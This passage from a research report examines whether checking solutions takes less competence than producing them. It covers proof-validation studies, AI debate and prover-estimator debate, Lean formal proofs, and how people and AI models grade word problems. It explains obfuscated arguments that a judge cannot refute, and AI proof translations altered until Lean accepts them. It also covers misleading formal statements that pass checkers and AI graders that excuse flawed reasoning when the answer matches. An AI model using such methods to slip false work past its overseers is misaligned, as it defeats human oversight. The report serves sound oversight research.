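One of the harder arguments includes the statement that a number leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4 cannot be a perfect square. To check it, two mathematicians each had to produce work that was not on the page. Such a number is odd, so one squared a general odd number, got (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1, and saw that the remainder is always 1. The other calculated the squares of 5, 6, 7 and 8, found only the remainders 0 and 1, tried 24 as a further test and accepted the statement.

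This supports the Seldens' claim that checking involves producing, but it also shows that checkers usually produce only small pieces of argument. The mathematicians accepted more than half of the statements without comment and built a full subproof in only 15 of the 77 doubtful cases. Informal reasons and examples take less work than a proof, but they are riskier, and the mathematicians relied on their knowledge of the subject to decide when to trust them. One said that in a familiar field they could tell whether the flow of an argument was right, but in a field like number theory they had to check every step logically because they did not trust their intuition. Another said they would probably just believe a published proof in an unfamiliar field. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejía-Ramos, 2011) likewise lists appealing to the authority of other mathematicians as one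 of three strategies, along with reading line by line and reading in larger modules.

Argument (c) shows the clearest contrast between the students and the mathematicians. The student who changed their mind about (d) could follow (c) as far as n × n = 3x but could not see how to reach the conclusion from there, and was unsure whether the argument or their own understanding was at fault. All eight of Weber's mathematicians saw that the fact about primes would fill the gap, but they disagreed about whether a student was allowed to leave it out. Five called the argument invalid, two called it valid, and one declined to judge without knowing what the class had already proved.

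### Where experts and novices look

People may not be able to report everything they do while checking a proof, and thinking aloud may change how they check it. Inglis and Alcock therefore recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University. The participants read six arguments, alone and without a time limit, and judged whether each was valid. The first four arguments were the Seldens'.

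Three of the six arguments contained clear mistakes: (a), (d), and a purported proof that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1. The mathematicians rejected these in all 36 of their judgments. The students accepted them in 28 of 54 judgments (52%). Eleven of the 18 students accepted (d), the same number who accepted the sound argument (b).

The students and mathematicians did not differ significantly in how long they took overall, but the students spent 55% of their time looking at formulas and the mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent about six minutes on formulas in total, and the mathematicians spent longer on the words, where the logic of a proof mostly lies. The mathematicians' eyes also moved from one line to another about 79 times per argument, compared with 53 for the students, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.

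Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for warrants. To test this, they classified each step from one line to the next in the argument about primes by whether it needed a warrant. Then they counted how often a reader looked at a line, went back to the one before and returned. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where a step needed a warrant than where it did not, and students 5.0 more times. But six steps in the argument need a warrant and only two do not. If the counts are totals, readers who went back and forth more at every step would also show a larger difference, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears.

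Even if the mathematicians were looking for warrants, the students may have lacked either the ability or the persistence to find them. The students also went back more often where a step needed a warrant, so Inglis and Alcock suggest that they may have recognised the need for one but put less effort into finding it. If so, training in how to read proofs might close some of the gap without making the students any better at writing them.

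Comparisons between experts and novices can't show which of their differences explains the experts' accuracy. The mathematicians had written more proofs than the students, but they had also read more proofs and knew more mathematics. Separating these effects requires measuring skill at both producing and checking in people with similar training, as researchers have done by correlating the two.

### Mathematicians who disagree

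Selden and Selden assumed that mathematicians agree almost uniformly about whether an argument is a proof. Inglis and Alcock found much less agreement on the arguments without clear mistakes. Five of the 12 mathematicians rejected (b), the argument that the Seldens considered sound. They rejected (c) by seven to five and split six to six on an argument from calculus.

Some of the objections were about style. One mathematician thought that (b) had most of the ingredients of a proof, but in the wrong order and with too little explanation. Others raised mathematical doubts. One pointed out that whether the calculus argument is valid depends on how its author defines the exponential function and the logarithm, and the argument doesn't state those definitions. Some of the mathematicians may have missed problems that others saw. They may also have had different standards for how much an author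 can leave to the reader.

Mathematicians were unanimous about false statements and about an assumed conclusion, but they disagreed about gaps, so verdicts in mathematics are not always clear. Knowing how to write proofs is evidently not enough to decide how large a gap is acceptable. A checker also needs to know what the intended readers already accept.

### Reading to check and reading to understand

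Several of Weber's mathematicians said they first read through a proof to get the overall idea and then went back for the details. The eye movements recorded at Loughborough did not match this description. On average, mathematicians were halfway through their reading time when they first looked at an argument's last line. One of them said afterwards that she would typically scan a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed that she had not.

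Weber and Mejía-Ramos objected that the arguments were too short to reveal how mathematicians normally read. In their survey, 92% of mathematicians agreed that they often start by skimming a proof in a respected journal. Inglis and Alcock responded in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (2018), for which they recorded ten mathematicians reading research papers of 4 to 53 pages in their own fields. They defined skimming as reaching the last third of a paper within the first third of the reading time, and none of the ten did this. They acknowledge that the definition may be too strict, since spending an hour on a long paper could itself count as skimming. The mathematicians were also reading to prepare a summary, not to check for errors.

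The dispute matters because a simple way to help novices would be to give them the experts' method as a list of instructions. If experts describe their method inaccurately, the list could omit the part that works. Weber's finding that mathematicians check an argument's structure first may still be right, because a reader can often identify the structure from the opening assumptions without looking ahead to the end.

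In a later eye-tracking experiment, experts and novices each read two proofs, one to understand it and the other to judge whether it was valid. Their reading behaviour differed negligibly between the two tasks, as one would expect if people can check a proof only by understanding it. But similar eye movements can accompany different thoughts, and both groups may have checked the proof they were only asked to understand, or failed to check the other.

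### Knowing what to look at

John Wentworth makes a similar case about expertise in general. In reply to the claim that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field, Wentworth argues that the hardest part of most expert work is figuring out which questions to ask and what to pay attention to. A checker has to do this too, so checking saves little effort where figuring that out is most of the work.

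Wentworth's example is that non-hackers can't tell which hackers are good. Another participant answers that it is still easier to see whether a particular hack works than to invent one. Wentworth replies that whether it works is only one of the relevant questions. A good programmer also cares whether other people can understand the code and change it later, and an outsider would not think to ask about that. In this report's terms, the outsider can do an answer check but does not know what else needs checking.

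Argument (d) fits this description well. Its algebra is correct, and most of the students did not think to ask whether it started and finished in the right places. Outside mathematics the claim is harder to test. Wentworth says clear examples are rare because work whose main difficulty is knowing what to ask also tends to be hard for outsiders to follow. This may be true, but the general claim then rests mostly on judgment about particular fields.

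Paul Christiano, who defends the opposite view, replies that a mediocre researcher in theoretical computer science can recognise an important new idea they could not have come up with. This checker is still a member of the field, but his point is that checking may take only part of the producer's knowledge, and the studies of proofs give that some support. Selden and Selden suspect that students could learn proof frameworks fairly easily, because using them does not require understanding the theorem's concepts deeply. A student who had learned to compare an argument's first and last lines with the theorem could catch the flaw in (d) without being able to write (b).

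A checker needs even less knowledge once someone has pointed out where to look, as in Leike's example of an assistant that reports bugs in code. Eight of the 18 students at Loughborough accepted the purported proof about primes, which contains the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. Anyone who knows what a prime is can confirm that the claim fails for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. The hard part was suspecting the claim and thinking of 9 as a counterexample.

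Specialists can also miss a flaw that they are able to confirm once someone points it out. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. Percy Heawood then produced a map on which Kempe's method fails. Other mathematicians could confirm the flaw by applying the method to that map, although none of them had found it earlier.

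Without such help, the checker does not know in advance which part of the producer's knowledge they will need for a particular solution. Weber's mathematicians had enough general training to settle all but six of the 225 statements they judged, even though number theory was not their field. But a verdict on a proof depends on every line. Four of the eight mathematicians could not decide whether one statement in the first of the harder arguments was justified, so they could not say with confidence whether the argument was a proof.

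## The case that it depends on the form of the solution

A third view accepts much of both earlier arguments. It holds that checking a solution can take far less competence than producing it, but only if the producer supplies it in a form that suits the checker. Weber's mathematicians would not have had to build subproofs if the authors had included them. In this section, "easier" mainly means possible with less knowledge.

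### Answers with a routine test

A certificate requires the least of a checker, who can follow a routine without knowing why it works. For example, the number 3 can serve as a certificate that 7 is prime. The checker divides each power of 3 from 3¹ to 3⁶ by 7 and gets the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which include every number from 1 to 6. This cannot happen with a composite number, because the remainders would miss the multiples of its factors. Every prime has a certificate of this kind, and for large primes a shortcut lets the checker skip most of the powers. Someone had to prove that the routine never passes a composite number, but the proof does not have to be repeated for each certificate.

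Even a long certificate can be quick to check. According to the PCP theorem, proved in 1992, a producer can rewrite the certificate for any problem in NP as a probabilistically checkable proof. The checker reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, while a purported proof of a false claim passes at most half the time. Twenty independent checks bring the chance of false acceptance below one in a million (0.5²⁰).

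Spot checks are much weaker on an ordinary proof than on a rewritten one. If one step in a 1,000-step proof is wrong, someone who reads 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of seeing it. The rewriting adds so much redundancy that a false claim causes inconsistencies throughout the text. But the theorem applies only where an exact machine test already exists, so it saves the checker time without making an informal argument any easier to judge.

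### Solutions split into small steps

When there is no certificate, the producer can write out the solution in steps small enough for the checker to follow. A novice who doesn't understand "by symmetry" might understand the five simple steps behind it. But the checker then has more steps to judge, and the small chances of misjudging each one add up.

Suppose a checker rejects each sound step 2% of the time, independently, and rejects the whole solution if any step seems wrong. The checker will then reject a sound 50-step solution about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). To reduce that to 5%, the checker would have to misjudge only about one sound step in 1,000.

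Reading doubtful steps twice reduces wrong rejections but lets more errors through. If the checker rejects a step only when it seems wrong on two independent readings, the rate of wrong rejections per sound step falls to 0.04%, and only about 2% of sound solutions are rejected. But a checker who notices a wrong step 80% of the time on one reading will notice it on both only 64% of the time, and so will let it through in 36% of cases instead of 20%. Two readings by the same person are also unlikely to be independent, since a misunderstanding often survives rereading. The estimated share of sound solutions rejected also assumes that wrong rejections of different steps are independent. If one misunderstanding tends to cause several wrong rejections in the same solution, fewer solutions are affected.

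Splitting a solution into steps that people can check can also make it too long to write. Barnes and Christiano (2020) point out in *Debate update* that experts reason with sophisticated concepts, which they trust partly from experience. They can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty for AI, where the version of a computation that people can judge may be too long for the AI to produce, even when the version that another AI can judge is short.

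### Arguments open to challenge

A person does not have to judge every step if someone else looks for the bad ones. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose accepting an AI model's answer if no rival model can point to an error that a verifier confirms within a fixed limit on effort. Like Christiano, they expect that people can confirm an error once someone has pointed it out.

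Rival models can also object that an answer leaves out something the verifier needs, and the answer fails if the verifier agrees. This turns Christiano's advice to send unclear work back into a rule. If the verifier never confirms a false report, a confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong. But an answer may survive only because its critics were weak, as Marro and colleagues acknowledge.

Debate lets the producer and the critic reply to each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two AI systems receive a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and each system tries to win. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

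In an example from "AI Safety via Debate", Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen wrongly. The debate should therefore end only when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

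The judge can settle a large question because the debaters narrow their disagreement. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. The judge asks Alice for the number in each half of the range. Alice answers 97 and 76, and the judge confirms these add up to 173. Bob says the second number is wrong, so Alice splits the upper half in the same way. After ten halvings they disagree only about whether 1,003 is prime, and Bob points out that 17 × 59 = 1,003. The judge has done ten additions and one multiplication, and doubling the range would add only one more round.

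The same method works on a chain of reasoning. Alice states what the argument has established by the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. Six halvings reduce 50 steps to one, so the judge makes seven judgments, one at each split and one on the final step. If the judge wrongly rejects sound material 2% of the time, a sound argument fails about 13% of the time, compared with 64% when the judge has to approve all 50 steps.

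Debate can also handle claims that something is absent, which often have no short certificate. If Alice claims that a plan has no flaw, Bob wins by naming one, so his failure to name one is evidence for Alice. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play and a polynomial number of rounds, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies a fixed rule without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave how well people judge debates to experiments.

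### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the example about primes, Bob always knew which half was wrong. Barnes and Christiano tried debate with human debaters and judges and found that debaters often can't tell which part of an argument is wrong. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was flawed, though neither could find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

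Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. Suppose Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime, and splits the claim in two: it has no factor below some number X, and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to know which. If Bob guesses, Alice splits the range he chose in the same way. After many rounds, the judge will almost certainly be looking at a small range that contains no factor, so Alice wins even though her original claim is false.

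If the judge let Bob win just for saying that there must be a flaw somewhere, a dishonest Bob could beat any sound argument. Inspecting a sample of steps hardly helps the judge tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one, because almost every step in the obfuscated one is also correct. If one step in a million is wrong, a judge who inspects 1,000 steps at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

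Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular trick to defeat debate, because Bob could explain that factors are very hard to find, so failing to name one proves little. They worry more about ordinary subjects, because they believe they can construct such arguments for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the false answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false premises to support the false answer easily.

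Honest arguments on the same questions were also long. Two contained about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, a threshold Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. Their examples show that obfuscation is possible in everyday language, but not how often it would succeed.

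They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. In complexity theory terms, limiting debaters to polynomial time shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use random numbers and may occasionally be wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

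*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice then chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. In each round, if Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she gains in proportion to its size.

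In the factoring example, suppose Alice splits the possible values of the smaller factor into two ranges, each equally likely to contain it, and makes two claims: that the first range doesn't contain the factor, and that the second doesn't. Bob can answer that exactly one claim is false, with a 50% chance for each. To gain anything, Alice would have to know which claim is true, but she can't find the factor either.

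Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, can always limit a dishonest Alice to a very small average gain. An honest Alice can win if she can answer every subquestion correctly and the argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

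Suppose two-thirds of studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If a conclusion instead needs all of 50 steps to be right, a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 50% chance of error in the conclusion when no two steps fail together, so ρ is 50.

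Most mathematical proofs resemble the second case. Splitting a proof into halves keeps ρ at 2 for each split, but the average payoff that the theorem guarantees to an honest Alice is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels. A million-step proof has 20 levels, so the guaranteed payoff is 1/2²¹, or about one two-millionth. Bob would need so much computation to keep errors below that level that the protocol would save nothing over writing out the whole proof. Splitting into more parts at once also raises the bound on Bob's computation, which includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, or over a billion for ten subclaims.

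If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when they are sound. The method therefore works better for questions settled by pooling a lot of evidence than for questions settled by a long deduction. The theorem also assumes that human judgment is always correct on the smallest questions. The July 2026 version corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

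### Formal proofs

A formal proof spells out every step in a language exact enough for software to check. One widely used system is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013. In Lean, the statement that 3 is odd means that 3 = 2k + 1 for some number k. A proof supplies k = 1 and the calculation, and a program of about 8,000 lines, called the kernel, then checks the proof. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), explains that it makes no difference whether a person or an unreliable AI system found the proof, because only the kernel has to be trustworthy.

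Writing a proof in Lean removes much of the work that makes validation hard. The flawed proof about two odd numbers would fail in Lean because the definition of odd gives a separate integer for each number, and no rule lets the author assume that those integers are equal. Weber's mathematicians disagreed about whether a student could leave out a fact about primes, but in Lean the author has to prove the fact or cite an existing proof. Human checking errors also don't accumulate over a long proof, because the software can apply the same rules to millions of steps.

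The producer has to do the extra work of writing a formal proof. Fortnow's post in Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), describes the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. A commenter on the post reports factors of around 1,000 for some results in complexity theory, written for a system similar to Lean. Fortnow adds that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves, because AI can do it.

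Long proofs can still be awkward to run. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Lean blog post, Anthropic asked an outside reviewer to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the reviewer's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend the reviewer a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean's kernel can also contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel accepted the disproof because of a bug. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it, because of a different bug that its developers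 had already fixed. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel bug ready an hour after receiving the report.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) reports knowing of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI-assisted search had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, although the mistakes were found through a deliberate search rather than by someone noticing a false proof already in use.

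Lean now comes with several more checkers. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one of them, con-leche, has been formally proved never to accept a contradiction. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and it does not rule out bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. If several up-to-date checkers accept a proof, an error in the kernel is a much smaller worry than an error in the statement being proved.

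### What a person must still judge

Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but not that the statement means what its reader thinks. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

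That mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The misleading version used such a subtraction instead of requiring two primes to add up exactly to the target, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the condition for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written was true.

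Reading a statement can take much less knowledge than proving it. Anyone who knows school algebra and how Lean treats 0 can find the mistake in Xena's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. For other theorems, even the statement takes specialist knowledge to understand. Xena reports that a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that human experts have checked. The statement of a theorem classifying all finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional cases, known as sporadic groups.

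According to Xena, the best evidence that this statement is correct is that the software found a proof of it. This is reasonable for accidental errors, since most slips in the definitions would presumably make the classification false. The proof is weaker evidence if the producer could have adjusted the definitions to make the statement provable.

Even when the formal statement is right, its proof may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is then true, but the written proof may still be wrong. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs halt. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often translation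 goes wrong in practice. Readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the mismatch between the proofs, but those who want to rely on the written argument still have to check it.

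## Whether people succeed more often at checking than at producing

The most direct test is to give the same people both tasks and compare how often they succeed, as two large studies did. Teenagers were better at choosing proofs than at writing them, while adults were about as good at grading solutions to word problems as at solving the problems themselves. Psychologists have also compared the two tasks in mental arithmetic, though they mostly measured time because adults rarely get small sums wrong. Their experiments help explain how someone could judge an answer without first working it out.

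### Choosing proofs and writing them

In *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra*, Healy and Hoyles (2000) surveyed 2,459 high-attaining pupils aged 14 to 15. The pupils chose among several arguments for a statement in some questions and wrote their own proofs in others. They were significantly better at choosing correct proofs than at writing them.

Most of the pupils found writing proofs very hard. Only 22% fully proved a familiar statement, that the sum of two odd numbers is always even, and only 3% fully proved an unfamiliar one, that if p and q are odd, then (p + q) × (p − q) is always a multiple of 4. The second statement has a one-sentence proof. The sum and the difference of two odd numbers are both even, and the product of two even numbers is a multiple of 4. Many pupils who did not think of this argument could probably have followed it, since it uses only facts about odd and even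 numbers.

The pupils judged other people's arguments less well than the overall comparison suggests. One list gave arguments that the sum of two even numbers is always even. In one of them, the writer let x and y be any whole numbers, called their sum z, rearranged the equation several times and concluded that the statement was true. The argument never uses the fact that x and y are even, so if it worked, it would also prove that 1 + 2 is even. But it looks like algebra, and 42% of pupils picked it as the argument that would earn the best mark. Only 12% rated its validity fully correctly, fewer than the 22% who could prove the familiar statement.

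Not all of the 42% believed the argument. They were predicting what a teacher would reward, and a pupil can expect algebra to get a good mark without being able to follow it. When Healy and Hoyles asked pupils which argument was closest to what they would write themselves, the pupils tended to avoid algebra and prefer arguments they could evaluate. The 12% is more direct evidence about checking, but "fully correctly" is a strict standard, and some of the other 88% may have had doubts about the argument.

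Choosing from a short list also makes people look better at checking than they are. If half the arguments on a list are sound, a pupil who picks at random will choose a sound one half the time. Since 42% chose the flawed algebra, at most 58% chose a sound argument. That is far above 22%, but not far above the 50% expected from guessing on such a list.

A pupil given a list can also compare the arguments, notice that one covers every case while another only gives examples, and so pick the better one without being sure that it is right. Someone who receives a single solution has nothing to compare it with. Every list also included a sound argument, so no pupil had to conclude that all the arguments were wrong, which a person supervising AI might have to do.

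The pupils also chose and wrote proofs for different statements, so part of the gap could come from the statements rather than the tasks. The choice of statements might have favoured writing in one respect. Pupils who had just read a sound algebraic proof about two even numbers could have turned it into a proof about two odd numbers just by replacing 2a and 2b with 2a + 1 and 2b + 1.

A fairer design would use one statement and randomly assign half the pupils to write a proof and half to judge whether a single argument is sound or flawed. Selden and Selden's interviews came closer to this, since the eight undergraduates tried to prove the theorem before checking arguments for it. The survey was not designed this way, so it shows that many pupils can pick out a proof they could not write, but not how much easier checking is.

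### Solving and grading word problems

The experiment by Sun and colleagues avoids several of these difficulties. Its 195 participants graded solutions one at a time, and both tasks used the same set of 60 grade-school word problems. No participant saw the same problem twice, but across the group, some participants solved each problem and others graded each of the three kinds of solution to it. Half the participants solved problems first and half graded first. Participants could use calculators but not AI.

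Participants graded each solution from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted any grade below 3 as a rejection. The results were:

| Task | Correct | Flaws caught minus false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a problem | 80.8% | – |
| Grading a sound solution | 83.1% | – |
| Grading a wrong answer | 80.3% | 63.4 points |
| Grading a right answer with flawed reasoning | 74.5% | 57.6 points |

The success rates for solving and grading are close. Each rate is based on 585 responses, three from each participant. With that many responses, the standard error is about as large as the 2.3 points by which participants did better at grading sound solutions than at solving, so that difference could easily be chance. They did 6.3 points worse at grading flawed reasoning than at solving, which is a statistically significant difference. Of the four tasks, participants were quickest at grading sound solutions.

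These results do not fit well with the paper's opening premise, taken from earlier psychological research, that people are typically better at evaluating reasoning than at producing it. Sun and colleagues are mainly interested in AI models, which did much worse at grading than at solving. The gap for people was small by comparison, but it still favoured solving, and people were not clearly more successful at checking in any of the results.

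The last column of the table shows discrimination, which is how much more often a checker rejects flawed solutions than sound ones. Participants rejected 74.5% of the solutions with flawed reasoning and 16.9% of the sound ones, a difference of 57.6 points. Someone who rejected solutions at random would score zero, however many they rejected, and a perfect checker would score 100.

Discrimination also corrects for guessing without assuming that guessers accept and reject equally often. Suppose a checker knows the correct verdict for a fraction k of both sound and flawed solutions, and rejects the rest with probability g. The checker then rejects k + (1 − k)g of the flawed solutions and (1 − k)g of the sound ones. The difference is k, whatever the value of g. On this model, participants knew the verdict about 58% of the time when only the reasoning was flawed, and rejected about 40% of the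 solutions they were unsure about. By comparison, the solving rate was 81%.

However, the two tasks also had different standards of success. Sun and colleagues scored solving by the final answer alone, so a participant who reached the right answer through muddled or incomplete working got full credit, whereas a grader had to reject the same working in someone else's solution. Marking the participants' own reasoning as strictly could only have lowered the solving score or left it unchanged. Stricter marking could therefore make checking look better by comparison, while the correction for guessing makes it look worse than the raw scores do, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

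### Which flaws people missed

The researchers created flawed reasoning by shuffling the steps of a solution, removing an essential step, or deleting a fact from the problem so that the solution used an unexplained number. They also had an AI model write solutions that merely asserted the right answer in academic language.

Participants did worst on solutions with missing steps, where their success rate was near chance. But they evidently noticed many of the gaps. They rejected only 17% of sound solutions, so if they rejected about half of the solutions with a missing step, they were around three times as likely to reject one of these as a sound one. If the four kinds of flaw were equally common, the success rate on the other three must have averaged about 83%, slightly better than on solutions with wrong answers.

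A missing step is also the flaw most open to disagreement. In one problem from the dataset, a 60-mile bike trip has a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution shows that 40 miles remain after the first stop and then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles, without writing 40 − 15 = 25. A reader can do that subtraction almost instantly and may decide the solution deserves full marks.

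The instructions may have contributed to the errors. Participants saw six graded example solutions. One lost marks for putting steps in the wrong order, and another for using a fact not given in the question. None had a missing step, although the written rubric did mention "logical leaps". Some participants may therefore have seen the gap but not thought it should lose marks.

The solutions that give an answer without deriving it can be debatable too. One such solution is to a problem in which Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. It gives 20 trucks by a nonsensical "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but it also includes a correct check that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles. A strict grader would reject the solution because it never derives the 20, and a lenient one could reply that the check is enough to confirm the answer.

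These disagreements matter less for wrong answers, which people should reject under any standard. Participants still accepted about a fifth of the wrong answers, even though a grader with a calculator could have solved the problem and compared the results. Graders earned only ten cents for each correct response on top of a $10 fee, so more careful graders might do better. More careful solvers might too, since solving paid the same bonus.

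### What the averages leave out

Most participants could solve most of the problems, and someone grading a solution had about a four-in-five chance of being able to solve that problem themselves. The study therefore mainly tests checkers who are able to do the work, and it can't settle whether people can check solutions to problems they can't solve.

The averages are compatible with very different answers to that question. People who could not solve a problem may have graded the flawed reasoning as well as everyone else, and so been right 74.5% of the time, or they may have only guessed and been right half the time. In the second case, the people who could solve the problem would have had to be right about 80% of the time to produce the same average, since 0.808 × 80.3% + 0.192 × 50% = 74.5%. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask people to solve and grade the same problems.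 But doing one task first could help with the other, because a person who solves a problem first has an answer to compare with the solution, and a person who grades first has seen how to solve it.

The problems also involved little search, since a grade-school word problem usually takes a few steps and an adult can often see what to do at each one. The search argument implies that people should succeed about as often at solving such problems as at checking solutions to them. The pupils in Healy and Hoyles' survey had to find an idea, so they had more to gain from being shown one. This difference fits the results of both studies, but the studies differ in too many other ways for it to be a firm explanation of why their results differ.

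The flaws in the word problems were also artificial. The researchers or an AI model added them deliberately, and the model had instructions to make the wrong answers look like genuine attempts. Mistakes that people make by accident might be harder to spot, because they tend to seem reasonable to other people, or easier, because a person's confusion often shows in their work.

### Checkers that only compare answers

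Nine AI models took the same kinds of test. All solved at least 94.7% of the problems and rejected at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. When the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, they rejected between 25.2% (OpenAI's o1) and 83.4% (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5) of the solutions, with GPT-5 at 51.6%. The models' test included both grade-school problems and harder competition problems, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the human ones. Still, most models were much better than people at solving problems and worse at noticing bad reasoning.

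Sun and colleagues trace much of this to a shortcut. A model often solves the problem itself, gets the same answer as the solution, and then overlooks or explains away the faulty steps. To test whether the matching answer was responsible, the researchers took cases in which four models whose internals they could inspect had wrongly accepted a solution, and replaced the model's internal representation of the right answer with its representation of a wrong one. The reasoning in the solution stayed the same, but the model changed its verdict in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

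Checkers can solve the problem themselves and compare answers, but this tests the answer, not the reasoning. It also saves no effort, since they still have to produce a solution. Checking can take less competence than producing only if checkers have some other way to reach a verdict, and psychologists have looked for one by studying how people check sums.

### Whether people work out a sum before judging it

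In a typical experiment on mental arithmetic, people either solve a problem such as 3 + 4 = or decide whether a complete equation such as 3 + 4 = 9 is true. According to Zbrodoff and Logan's *When it hurts to be misled* (2000), perhaps the first theory in the field was that people judge an equation by producing the answer and comparing it with the one shown. If so, checking a sum involves all the work of solving it plus a comparison, and people could not check a sum they could not solve, except by a lucky guess.

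The rival theory likens checking to recognition and producing to recall. A person may be unable to recall an actor's name but recognise it at once on a list. Similarly, someone might recognise 3 + 4 = 7 as a whole, without first retrieving the 7. If so, a person could correctly check an answer that they could not produce.

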